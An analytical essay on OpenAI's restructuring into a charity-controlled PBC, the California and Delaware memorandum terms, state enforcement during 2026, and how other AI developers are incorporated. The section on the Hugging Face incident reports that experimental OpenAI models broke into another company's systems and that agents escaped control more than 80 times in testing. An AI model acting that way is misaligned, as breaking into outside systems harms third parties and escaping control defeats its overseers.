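Paragraph 8 goes well beyond what Delaware's PBC statute requires of directors. On safety and security issues, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns or any other interest. OpenAI had to write this requirement into OpenAI Group's charter. The requirement is in the same article as the mission, so the company can't remove it without the Foundation's approval.

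In the earlier example of a six-month delay for testing, an ordinary PBC's board could release the product on time because the delay would cost shareholders too much, but OpenAI Group's board can't use that reason.

It could still reach the same decision for another reason. The OpenAI Charter, OpenAI's statement of principles, says the organisation must be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how AGI affects society. A director might sincerely argue that a delay would let a less careful rival take the lead, or use up money needed for safety research. Paragraph 8 therefore rules out a motive more than any particular decision, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which motive led to a decision.

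The rule's limits are also uncertain. It covers everything the SSC does, but the memorandum doesn't define a safety or security issue. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule didn't explicitly cover other decisions in which profit and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

Delaware's statute allowed paragraph 8 without requiring it. LoPucki criticises state corporate law as permissive, but in this case that permissiveness let the attorneys general get a stricter charter.

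### The committee that can stop a release

Under paragraphs 9 and 11, the SSC can require OpenAI to reduce a risk or halt the release of a model, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Without this power, a company could defend a release by pointing to a threshold it had set itself. OpenAI must also sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, and must send California a copy.

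The committee's chair can attend all of OpenAI Group's board and committee meetings but isn't one of its directors. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, held the post when the deal closed. Under paragraph 10, the chair receives all the information the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get on safety and security.

The full extent of the SSC's power is harder to establish because the memorandum refers to "current practice" and to a board resolution of 15 September 2024, which was not public according to Not For Private Gain. The coalition doubted that part-time directors could supervise a company with thousands of employees unless the committee had its own staff and advisers. The memorandum doesn't require OpenAI to provide any.

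### Three weeks' warning

Under paragraph 19, the Foundation must tell California at least 21 days before it agrees to any of these changes:

1. a change of control of OpenAI Group
2. a change to its mission
3. the loss of the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, or a material reduction in its other Class N rights
4. a move of either headquarters out of California

The notice gives the attorney general time to act but no power to forbid the change. If Bonta's office objected, it would have to persuade the Foundation to reconsider or go to court. The 21 days don't start until the notice contains all the material facts. The office can hire experts at the Foundation's expense but must keep the costs reasonable.

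Other paragraphs help the state see problems earlier. Paragraph 18 requires members of a Foundation committee to be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior managers at least quarterly. Paragraph 17 requires OpenAI Group to publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, a requirement that Delaware's PBC statute does not impose.

### The same people on both boards

The Foundation's main power is to choose and dismiss OpenAI Group's directors. At closing, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board, so the Foundation's directors would mostly be judging themselves. Those who sit on both boards must serve the mission and its public beneficiaries when acting for the Foundation, but at OpenAI Group they must balance the mission against other interests, except on safety and security.

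OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the overlap as a way to "avoid fragmented governance" and keep the mission and commercial success advancing together. This is a reasonable aim for two organisations that need to cooperate, and shared directors will know the business well, but a charity that controls a company also needs to be able to oppose it. Not For Private Gain wrote that if the shared directors were loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's control would be "effectively meaningless".

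The memorandum does little about this problem. Paragraph 14 adds one more separate director within a year, and paragraph 21 requires the shared directors to attend annual training on their duties to each board. OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer gives the training with outside lawyers, so a company employee helps teach directors when to put the charity first.

Paragraph 15 requires a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent, meaning that they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgement. But the board itself decides whether a director has such a relationship. Obsolete pointed out that Altman was an employee, and that a watchdog project had documented possible conflicts of interest for three other directors, whose businesses were OpenAI customers or might benefit from its work. A strict test that excluded all four would have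 left only four of the eight directors independent, one short of a majority.

Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, was more hopeful. He told Obsolete that the deal was better than he had expected, and that the directors' duty to the mission gave the attorneys general a way to enforce it. The attorneys general could sue Foundation directors who failed to remove a reckless board, even if those directors sat on it themselves, a route that isn't open to critics of an ordinary PBC.

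### Who got what

OpenAI Group was worth about $500 billion when the deal closed:

| Holder | Share | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | 27% | $135 billion |
| Employees, former employees and other investors | 47% | $235 billion |

The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI Group's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, an average of about 17% a year. In exchange, the Foundation gave up its right to all profits above investors' caps.

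Whether this was a good trade depends mostly on how successful OpenAI becomes. Reuters reported in 2023 that the nonprofit's ordinary stake was about 2%. Suppose the old caps would have taken effect once the company had produced a total value of C. If its final value V was higher than that, the nonprofit would have received:

old structure = 0.02 × C + (V − C)

new structure = 0.26 × V

The two are equal when V is about 1.32 times C. OpenAI never disclosed the details of its caps, so the figures below simply assume that C was $1 trillion:

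| Final value of the company | Nonprofit's share, old structure | Nonprofit's share, new structure, before the warrant |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1,020 billion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4,020 billion | $1,300 billion |

The Foundation does much better than before if OpenAI becomes a very large company, but much worse if it becomes far larger. The warrant would reduce that shortfall. Obsolete cites a report that the warrant could bring the Foundation shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars at a $5 trillion valuation, but under these assumptions the shortfall at that valuation would be $2.7 trillion.

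OpenAI's founders had presented the caps as a way to share the gains from AGI if it produced extraordinary wealth, but the new structure gives the public less in that case. Altman said the caps had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not with many competitors. OpenAI's lawyers added that many investors had refused to put money into the old structure, and that keeping it would have left the nonprofit with a larger claim on a weaker company. Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, doubted this, arguing that a limit of 100 times the investment hardly restricts fundraising. His point is strong for investors who expected ordinary returns, but the caps may have put off those betting on enormous success.

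The warrant may also affect safety. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that it rewards the Foundation for rapid growth, even though the Foundation's committee is supposed to stop releases that are too risky. Ordinary shares create some of this conflict too, since the value of the Foundation's $130 billion stake depends on the company's success.

### How each side judged the result

Not For Private Gain had opposed the restructuring from the start, and in November 2025 it still called the outcome "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". But it considered the outcome substantially better than the December 2024 plan. The coalition particularly welcomed the duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions, the committee's power to halt releases and the Foundation's power to appoint directors.

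The coalition's main regrets concern what the old structure had reserved for the nonprofit. OpenAI had previously kept AGI out of Microsoft's licence, so the nonprofit could in principle have decided not to sell it. Under the new deal, Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, including any AGI, according to Fortune. In its Charter, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with a careful rival that comes close to AGI first and to help it instead. Under paragraph 4, OpenAI Group will publish the Charter as the principles it will use to pursue its mission. But the coalition noted that the promise isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would be legally binding.

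In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, wrote that OpenAI had made "several changes" after its talks with the two offices and was better for them. He also announced that the Foundation would commit $25 billion to curing diseases and protecting society from the risks of AI. His claim that OpenAI has the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry is hard to assess. Few competitors have a charity that can veto releases, but largely the same people run OpenAI's charity and the company.

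### Why OpenAI agreed

Neither attorney general had to prove in court that the state could block the restructuring. OpenAI needed the money and had a deadline, so even a lawsuit it eventually won could have been very expensive. The attorneys general would have had less influence over a company that was able to wait.

Obsolete argues that the attorneys general should have used that influence to stop the deal, because charity law allowed it only if it advanced the mission better than the existing structure did. It also notes that both are elected and that OpenAI had become economically and politically powerful. But settling had advantages for the public, because a trial might have ended with no new safeguards, or with a ruling that California had no authority over OpenAI's governance.

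The two states also had economic interests of their own. The California memorandum opens with several paragraphs about jobs, offices and tax revenue, and paragraph 1 keeps both headquarters in the state, subject to the mission and the directors' duties. California gains far more from OpenAI's offices than Delaware does from the capped franchise tax OpenAI pays for its charter.

Delaware officials treated the agreement as good for the state's reputation. *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (2025), from the Delaware Governor's Office, welcomed OpenAI's decision to "continue to call Delaware home". *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025), from the Office of Senator Chris Coons, said that the deal strengthened the state's position in corporate governance.

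Even so, this case departs from the usual pattern of charter competition. Seven months after SB 21 relaxed the law for controlling shareholders, Jennings made one of the state's most valuable companies accept a stricter charter. Her office answers to voters and represents a charity's beneficiaries, and it doesn't depend on companies' approval as the legislature does in Romano's theory.

Paragraph 8 is the best evidence of what this kind of supervision can achieve. OpenAI's managers had proposed to balance the mission against other interests even on safety, and its investors had pressed for a more conventional company. Campaigners had asked for a mission-first duty but had no legal power to impose it. The two attorneys general, who had authority over the charity, got that duty into the charter, though there is some doubt about who first suggested the final wording because the negotiations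 were private.

One success doesn't show how often this will work. Jennings's spokesperson said the state seldom intervenes this way and that such cases usually involve nonprofit hospitals, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* (2025). OpenAI's case was unusual because a charity controlled the company, the company urgently needed money, and two attorneys general were willing to spend a year on it.

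## How the OpenAI terms have been enforced since

Critics marked the first anniversary of OpenAI's agreement with California, on 27 October 2026, with the online *OpenAI Report Card*, which grades the company on its duties under the memorandum and the law. They mention a letter they sent to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in May 2026. The Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) announced that month that EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, had written to Bonta asking him to revisit the deal, so the critics probably belong to that coalition.

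Campaigners who want the deal reopened have a reason to grade harshly. Their facts about the boards are fairly reliable because the card links to OpenAI's own announcements, but some of their conclusions go beyond what the terms say.

### The first year, term by term

| Term | Position after a year |
|---|---|
| Two Foundation directors who don't sit on OpenAI Group's board | Met in September 2026 |
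| A majority of OpenAI Group's directors independent | Disputed, and the board itself decides who counts |
| Only the mission counts in safety decisions | Hard for outsiders to check |
| SSC can require safety measures or halt a release | No confirmed use |
| Yearly public report on the mission | Publication unconfirmed |

The clearest change is on the Foundation's board. On 9 September 2026, between six and seven weeks before the deadline, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano became the board's second separate director, alongside Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair. The critics call this the bare minimum and suspect a publicity move, since it came soon after a serious safety incident in July. They are right about the number of separate directors, but paragraph 14 of the memorandum didn't require OpenAI to choose someone who had spent years working on how to keep AI systems under control.

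In July 2026 two banking executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined the boards of both the Foundation and OpenAI Group, so nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board they are supposed to supervise. Only Kolter and Christiano do not. If the Foundation decides by simple majority, they would need the votes of four of those nine to dismiss a director of OpenAI Group. If Vélez and Vince had joined only the Foundation's board, the four directors without a seat on both boards would have needed two more votes.

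Some of the shared directors also have stakes in OpenAI's suppliers. According to the card, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. Sam Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all had personal stakes in Cerebras. Altman's stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI are worth more than $2 billion in total. Ten state attorneys general have asked the SEC to look into his dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public. This doesn't prove a breach of paragraph 15, but it gives outsiders a reason to distrust the board's judgement of who is independent.

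The card is less reliable on safety. It treats proper staffing of the SSC as a duty under the memorandum, but the memorandum doesn't require OpenAI to give the committee any staff. It says in one place that OpenAI closed four safety teams after the restructuring, and in another that the closures were spread over about two years, which would put some of them before the terms existed. It also reports that OpenAI removed the word "safety" from its mission statement, but this happened during the restructuring, before the duty to warn California of later changes to the mission applied.

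One of the four closures was that of the Preparedness team, which OpenAI dissolved just before the July incident, according to the card. Given the SSC's approval right under the terms, it would be useful to know whether the committee agreed.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, experimental models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

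The SSC's best-known power, to halt a release, would not have helped because OpenAI hadn't released these models. The committee can also require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and it could have applied that power to the tests if its members had known how dangerous they were. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble for weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The committee's members are part-time directors, who were unlikely to notice signs that the company itself had overlooked.

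Officials in many states responded, most of them without any special authority over OpenAI. In August a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from the company, as the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports. They also told OpenAI to stop the tests that had led to the break-in until it could show that it would run them responsibly. Individual states then took formal steps:

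| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal basis | Could any state do the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 August | Alabama announces a subpoena | Consumer protection | Yes, under a similar statute |
| 1 October | California announces a subpoena | Unconfirmed | Yes, if it rests on consumer law |
| 2 November | News of a Delaware subpoena | Unconfirmed | Yes, if it rests on consumer law |
| 16 November | California sues | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Yes, under similar laws |

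The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) is investigating whether OpenAI broke the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer laws. Its *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* contains 16 requests, which cover the July tests, OpenAI's safety measures, other break-ins by its models, and the names of employees who had raised concerns about testing. None is about what the Foundation's directors owed to the mission, because Alabama has no particular authority over that.

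California and Delaware can each choose which of their powers to use. Bonta's office opened its investigation in September and served the subpoena on September 30. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the subpoena was meant to compel more detail about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose. Bonta could have used his power to supervise charities to request the same material, but his later lawsuit relies on other laws, so this was probably a consumer investigation too.

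*Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported Delaware's subpoena a year after the state had approved the restructuring. This subpoena is harder to classify. Under consumer law, Kathy Jennings could ask roughly what Alabama asked. As the representative of the charity's beneficiaries, she could also ask whether the Foundation's directors had supervised safety as they promised, and only that kind of inquiry would test the 2025 terms.

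OpenAI already faced consumer investigations before July. Stan (2026) reported in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* that in June, 42 attorneys general were looking into user safety, data practices and child protection, and that New York had issued a subpoena. The Associated Press reported that Florida had sued OpenAI and Altman, accusing them of concealing serious risks of ChatGPT (Fischer, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company concealed serious risks*).

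### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco. The cover of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but no charity statute. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its tests. A public nuisance is an interference with rights that a community shares, such as the safe use of computer networks.

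These claims are probably easier to prove than a breach of the 2025 terms. The state can prove deception by comparing what OpenAI told the public with what OpenAI did, whereas proving a breach of paragraph 8, the mission-only rule, would require showing why OpenAI Group's directors decided as they did. Bonta accuses the company of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If the directors knowingly chose growth over safety, they would have broken paragraph 8 as well, but he doesn't need to prove that to win.

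Bonta is asking for court orders, the return of improperly obtained money, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI has acknowledged losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 of these incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, a trivial amount for a company worth hundreds of billions. Courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person misled, and a million misled Californians would bring the maximum to $2.5 billion per defendant.

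A court order would probably matter more than financial penalties. It could set rules for how OpenAI isolates and monitors experimental models, well before any release that the SSC could halt. Penalties against the Foundation would also be awkward for Bonta because they would come out of the charitable assets his office is supposed to protect.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and said OpenAI would keep working constructively with Bonta's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Other companies' problems wouldn't excuse misleading statements about OpenAI's own tests, but no court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI's statements were misleading.

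The Midas Project, a watchdog group, says OpenAI may also have broken a California law written for AI developers. According to the group, the company released its latest models without the risk assessments it had committed to publish, including for the danger of losing control of a model (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This claim also depends on a promise to the public, not on the Foundation's charitable purpose.

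### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, a founder who had left OpenAI, made the most ambitious attempt to enforce its mission. He sued for $150 billion, accusing OpenAI and Altman of abandoning a nonprofit meant to benefit humanity in favour of commercial interests, particularly through the partnership with Microsoft. OpenAI repeated that it had needed investors' money and added that Musk had supported commercial structures while he was involved.

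In May 2026 a federal jury in Oakland rejected Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI after deliberating for less than two hours. According to Tabios (2026), *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers then dismissed the case. The verdict was a major victory for OpenAI, but it didn't decide whether the company had abandoned its mission. That question will remain open unless an appeals court revives the case.

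Private suits over a charity's purpose rarely reach a jury. Donors usually can't sue over how a charity uses their money, because the law leaves that to the attorney general. Musk had unusual resources and a personal history with OpenAI, and he still lost because he sued too late. Time limits are a particular obstacle in such cases, because a charity can drift from its purpose over many years and a founder may complain only once the change is obvious. California's attorney general has ten years to bring a charity case.

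Musk also controls a competing AI developer and had led a bid for the nonprofit's assets. A rival may want to win damages or slow OpenAI down, and neither would necessarily make OpenAI's models safer. An attorney general has political motives but, unlike a rival, has a legal duty to represent the public.

The trial still produced evidence that others have used. Musk's lawyers obtained internal documents, and much of the report card's information about directors' investments comes from them. EyesOnOpenAI based its May letter on the same evidence. If documents from the trial showed that OpenAI had given Bonta's office inaccurate or incomplete information, he would have grounds to reopen the matter.

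### Attorneys general as guardians of the mission

An attorney general can sue on behalf of the Foundation's beneficiaries without having a stake in OpenAI, and can demand documents before suing. A private plaintiff normally has to file a case before demanding documents.

The states still depend heavily on what OpenAI tells them. OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27, so the investigation brought at least 50 others to light. Yet Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that Bonta accuses the company of obstructing his inquiry and answering his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. The memorandum entitles Bonta's office to regular meetings with OpenAI's managers, but the managers can tell the state only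 what they know, and more frequent meetings would not have helped much if OpenAI really did learn of the July attack from its victim.

A subpoena is also slow if the company resists, because the state has to ask a court to enforce it. Now that Bonta has sued, his lawyers can use the same procedures that produced the documents in Musk's case.

Staffing also limits enforcement. The complaint names eight lawyers besides Bonta, and the company they face can hire as many as it likes. States can pool their work, as the 42 attorneys general did, and California can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine a proposed change of control or mission. But neither arrangement gives the state staff who follow OpenAI's tests from day to day, which it would have needed in July.

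Voters elect the attorneys general of both California and Delaware, and elections probably encourage enforcement when the danger is visible. The Hugging Face incident alarmed the public, and Republican and Democratic attorneys general were soon competing to look tough. The overlap between OpenAI's two boards is just as important to the 2025 terms, but few voters will hear of it. A new attorney general may also care less about an agreement that a predecessor negotiated. The memorandum would still bind OpenAI, but nobody can make the office enforce it.

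The last worry is that a state won't confront a company it wants to keep. When Bonta accepted the restructuring, he listed the concessions he had won, including protection of charitable assets, safety, and OpenAI's commitment to stay in California (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025)). He still sued the company a year later, and Delaware, whose governor had celebrated OpenAI's presence there, sent it a subpoena. Wanting to keep OpenAI didn't stop either state from acting, at least after a scandal, but it could still affect which powers they use. A consumer case can end with a fine and better security, while a charity case could remove directors and unsettle the control of one of California's most valuable companies. Alabama has much less to lose from confronting OpenAI, but it can't bring a charity case on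 behalf of a Delaware charity based in San Francisco.

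## Which states and legal forms AI developers chose, and what leaving would take

California and Delaware can supervise OpenAI's mission because a charity controls the company. No other large American AI developer has that arrangement. The table shows what the others have instead. The rows for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are as of the start of 2026.

| Developer | State of incorporation | Legal form | Who elects the board | Who can enforce a public mission |
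|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Group | Delaware | PBC under a charity | OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation, two attorneys general through the Foundation, and large shareholders |
| Anthropic | Delaware | PBC | A trust (four seats) and the founders (three) | The trust, through its directors, and shareholders with $2 million of stock |
| SpaceX, including xAI | Texas | Ordinary corporation | Shareholders, with Elon Musk holding most votes | Nobody |
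| Google (Alphabet) | Delaware | Ordinary corporation | Shareholders, with two founders holding about half the votes | Nobody |
| Meta | Delaware | Ordinary corporation | Shareholders, with Mark Zuckerberg holding most votes | Nobody |
| Microsoft | Washington | Ordinary corporation | Shareholders, one vote per share | Nobody |
| Amazon | Delaware | Ordinary corporation | Shareholders, one vote per share | Nobody |

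All seven developers fit the pattern that Bebchuk and Hamdani found in 1999, when nearly every listed company had chosen either Delaware or its home state. Microsoft and SpaceX chose their home states. The other five chose Delaware, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which all have their headquarters in California.

An ordinary corporation can still announce a mission. Lévesque quotes Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, as promising to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", which is close to Anthropic's wording. But Alphabet's directors have no legal duty to keep that promise.

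### Anthropic's trust and founders' share

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies file before such a sale, calls the company's structure "novel". Anthropic completed the sale on 20 November and announced that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) describes Anthropic as the most valuable company with public benefit corporation (PBC) status.

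The Class A shares on sale carry one vote each but very little power. Most of the power belongs to two special shares with no right to profits.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the only Class T share, which lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. PBC status permits directors to put the mission first but doesn't require it, so the founders added a body that could choose directors willing to do so. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), they wanted to commit the company to safety while still letting investors earn a profit. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they choose their own successors. Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity, chairs the trust. The other trustees at the time of the filing were the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the national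 security specialist Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, and a fifth seat was empty.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), which carries a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, which it can do only indirectly. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that, according to Anthropic's filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. If they dislike a decision, they can advise the board or replace their directors.

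A company owned by the seven founders holds the other special share, Class F. It carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. New share issues can't dilute it. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes split in proportion to the Class A votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the Class F share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days.

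Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together these shares make up about a tenth of the company, which was worth roughly $1.4 trillion at the offering price. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company and 50.1% of the votes. If they then moved Anthropic to a state whose law made it worth 1% less, they would lose $280 million together, and the other shareholders would lose $13.7 billion. The founders would then be an extreme case of Bebchuk's later manager, though people who give away most of their fortune may not be trying to enrich themselves.

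When the founders' share ends, the board will split into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Shareholders could then replace only about a third of the directors in any year. Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone with no commitment to the mission comes to hold the trust's share. Its directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

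### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic's employees, apart from the founders, receive a third kind of special share, Class E, which votes on only a few matters. One of these votes can limit the trust's power to choose its four directors. For one designated director among the four, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the trustees' choice, or a removal without alleged misconduct, and send the decision to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. Daniela Amodei, a founder and Anthropic's president, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts controlled companies, and Anthropic is one because of the trust's power over the board.

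The employees could protect the mission from bad trustees, but they could also side with management against good ones. At OpenAI in November 2023, nearly all the staff sided with the chief executive against the board that had dismissed him. Anthropic's employees own shares that would lose value if the trust stopped a profitable product.

The trust has no expiry date, but others can change it. Under the original design, described in Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, sufficiently large supermajorities of shareholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), examines the charter in force just before the offering. Under that charter, the company could convert the Class T share into ordinary stock only with the consent of the trust and of supermajorities of several classes of shares.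 Any way of dissolving the trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October.

The offering moved the power to overrule the trust towards insiders. In September, Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve special voting rights for the founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he is right, the structure protects the trust well against outside investors, who can't change it alone, but less well against the people who run the company, whose decisions the trust exists to check.

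*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, as calling the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Frazier also found no explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus that the board must decide whether to release a dangerous model. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, although the Foundation's safety committee can step in.

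### xAI and SpaceX

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation. Its stated purpose was to create "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole", and Nevada law required it to publish a yearly report on its impact, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*.

In May 2024 xAI dropped its status as a public benefit corporation without announcing the change or giving a public reason. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. The change was visible in the records of Nevada's secretary of state, but hardly anybody noticed until August 2025, when CNBC reported on filings found by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* summarises that report). According to a video summary on Dailymotion, Musk's lawyer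 still described xAI as a public benefit corporation in a court document in May 2025, and xAI had never published an impact report.

The group accused xAI of adopting the status for publicity. Nobody outside the company can know its motive, but the status was evidently easy to adopt and drop. In the month it dropped the status, xAI also announced raising $6 billion. Investors normally have lawyers read the charter before investing that much, so they probably knew about the change and didn't mind.

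On 14 February 2024, two weeks after the Court of Chancery cancelled his Tesla pay, Musk announced that SpaceX had become a Texas corporation and urged other companies to leave Delaware too. SpaceX was then a private rocket company in which Musk held most of the votes, so outsiders learned of the move only once it was complete. It had little connection to AI until it bought xAI in February 2026, and it sold shares to the public a few months later.

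An AI developer that began with a legal duty to benefit society became part of an ordinary Texas corporation in under three years. No court or attorney general had to approve any step.

### A company with a controlling founder

Mark Zuckerberg could move Meta out of Delaware almost as easily. A Delaware company usually leaves through a conversion, in which it remains the same legal entity but swaps its Delaware charter for one from another state. The procedure has four steps:

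1. The board approves a plan of conversion.
2. Holders of a majority of the voting shares approve it.
3. Shareholders receive at least 20 days' notice before a meeting. If the founder approves the move by written consent instead, a listed company must send the other shareholders an information statement at least 20 days before the move takes effect.
4. The company files papers in both states and pays any Delaware tax it owes.

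Until 2022, Delaware required every shareholder to consent to this kind of conversion, so companies that wanted to leave usually merged into a new subsidiary elsewhere. The legislature then reduced the requirement to a majority. A founder with most of the votes can meet it alone, and can replace directors who refuse to propose the move.

Under the TripAdvisor ruling, other shareholders can't make the founder prove that the move is fair unless, for example, it would help company insiders escape an existing or threatened lawsuit. No official in either state asks whether the move is good for the public.

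### A PBC with a mission guardian

At Anthropic, the shareholder vote would be just as easy. Four of the seven founders could cast 50.1% of the votes, and since 2020 Delaware has not required more than a majority for a PBC to give up its status. The board is the main obstacle, because it must propose the move and the trust elects four of its seven members.

But one of the trust's four seats was still empty at the end of October, so the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three others, two of them founders. Under the charter that loops examined, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks a tie. If the new charter kept that rule, he and the other two directors outside the trust's control, together with the founders' share, could have approved a move even if every director the trust had chosen objected. The trustees can prevent this by filling the seat.

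The trust might also have a veto as a shareholder. Delaware law gives a class of shares a separate vote on charter amendments that harm it, but courts don't automatically extend this to harm from a merger. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), preferred shareholders got a vote on a merger that would have eliminated their rights because their charter covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Anthropic's charter needs similar words for the trust to be sure of a veto over a conversion that weakens the Class T share. Those words would probably not help if the new Texas or Nevada charter copied the share's rights exactly.

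Anthropic would have to tell its shareholders, but not any attorney general. As a listed company, it couldn't make the change as quietly as xAI did.

### Could OpenAI leave without telling California?

OpenAI Group's board, which the Foundation appoints, would also have to propose a move. The Foundation held 26% of the shares when the restructuring closed. If every share carries one vote, the Foundation would need support from the holders of about another 24%. Microsoft held 27% at the time and could have supplied those votes.

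If OpenAI left Delaware, shareholders who voted against the move might be able to demand cash for their shares at a fair value set by a court. Delaware exempts shares that are listed or have more than 2,000 registered holders, as long as investors keep stock in the converted company. OpenAI isn't listed yet, but a public offering would make its shares exempt on that condition. If the exemption didn't apply and holders of 5% of the company demanded cash, OpenAI would owe them about $42 billion at its June 2026 valuation.

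The more important question is whether the states would hear about the move beforehand. Suppose OpenAI Group became a Texas PBC, kept its headquarters in San Francisco and copied its charter word for word. The memorandum published by the California Attorney General (2025) has several clauses that might apply:

| Term | Would this move trigger it? |
|---|---|
| Notice of a change of control, paragraph 19(a) | No, the Foundation would still appoint the board |
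| Notice of a change to the mission, 19(b) | No, the wording would be the same |
| Notice of a change that materially reduces Class N rights, 19(c) | Only if the rights were weaker under Texas law |
| Notice of moving a headquarters, 19(d) | No |
| Foundation's approval, 7 | Only if the move changed the mission article or particularly harmed the Class N holder |
| Regular meetings with the state, 18 | The subject might come up, but with no fixed deadline |
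| Delaware's condition on notice | Almost certainly |

Paragraph 7 covers changes made "by way of merger or otherwise", the kind of wording that decided *Avatex*. It therefore stops OpenAI from using a conversion to remove the Foundation's powers without the Foundation's consent. But it would give California no say if the Foundation's directors, most of whom also sit on the company's board, supported the conversion.

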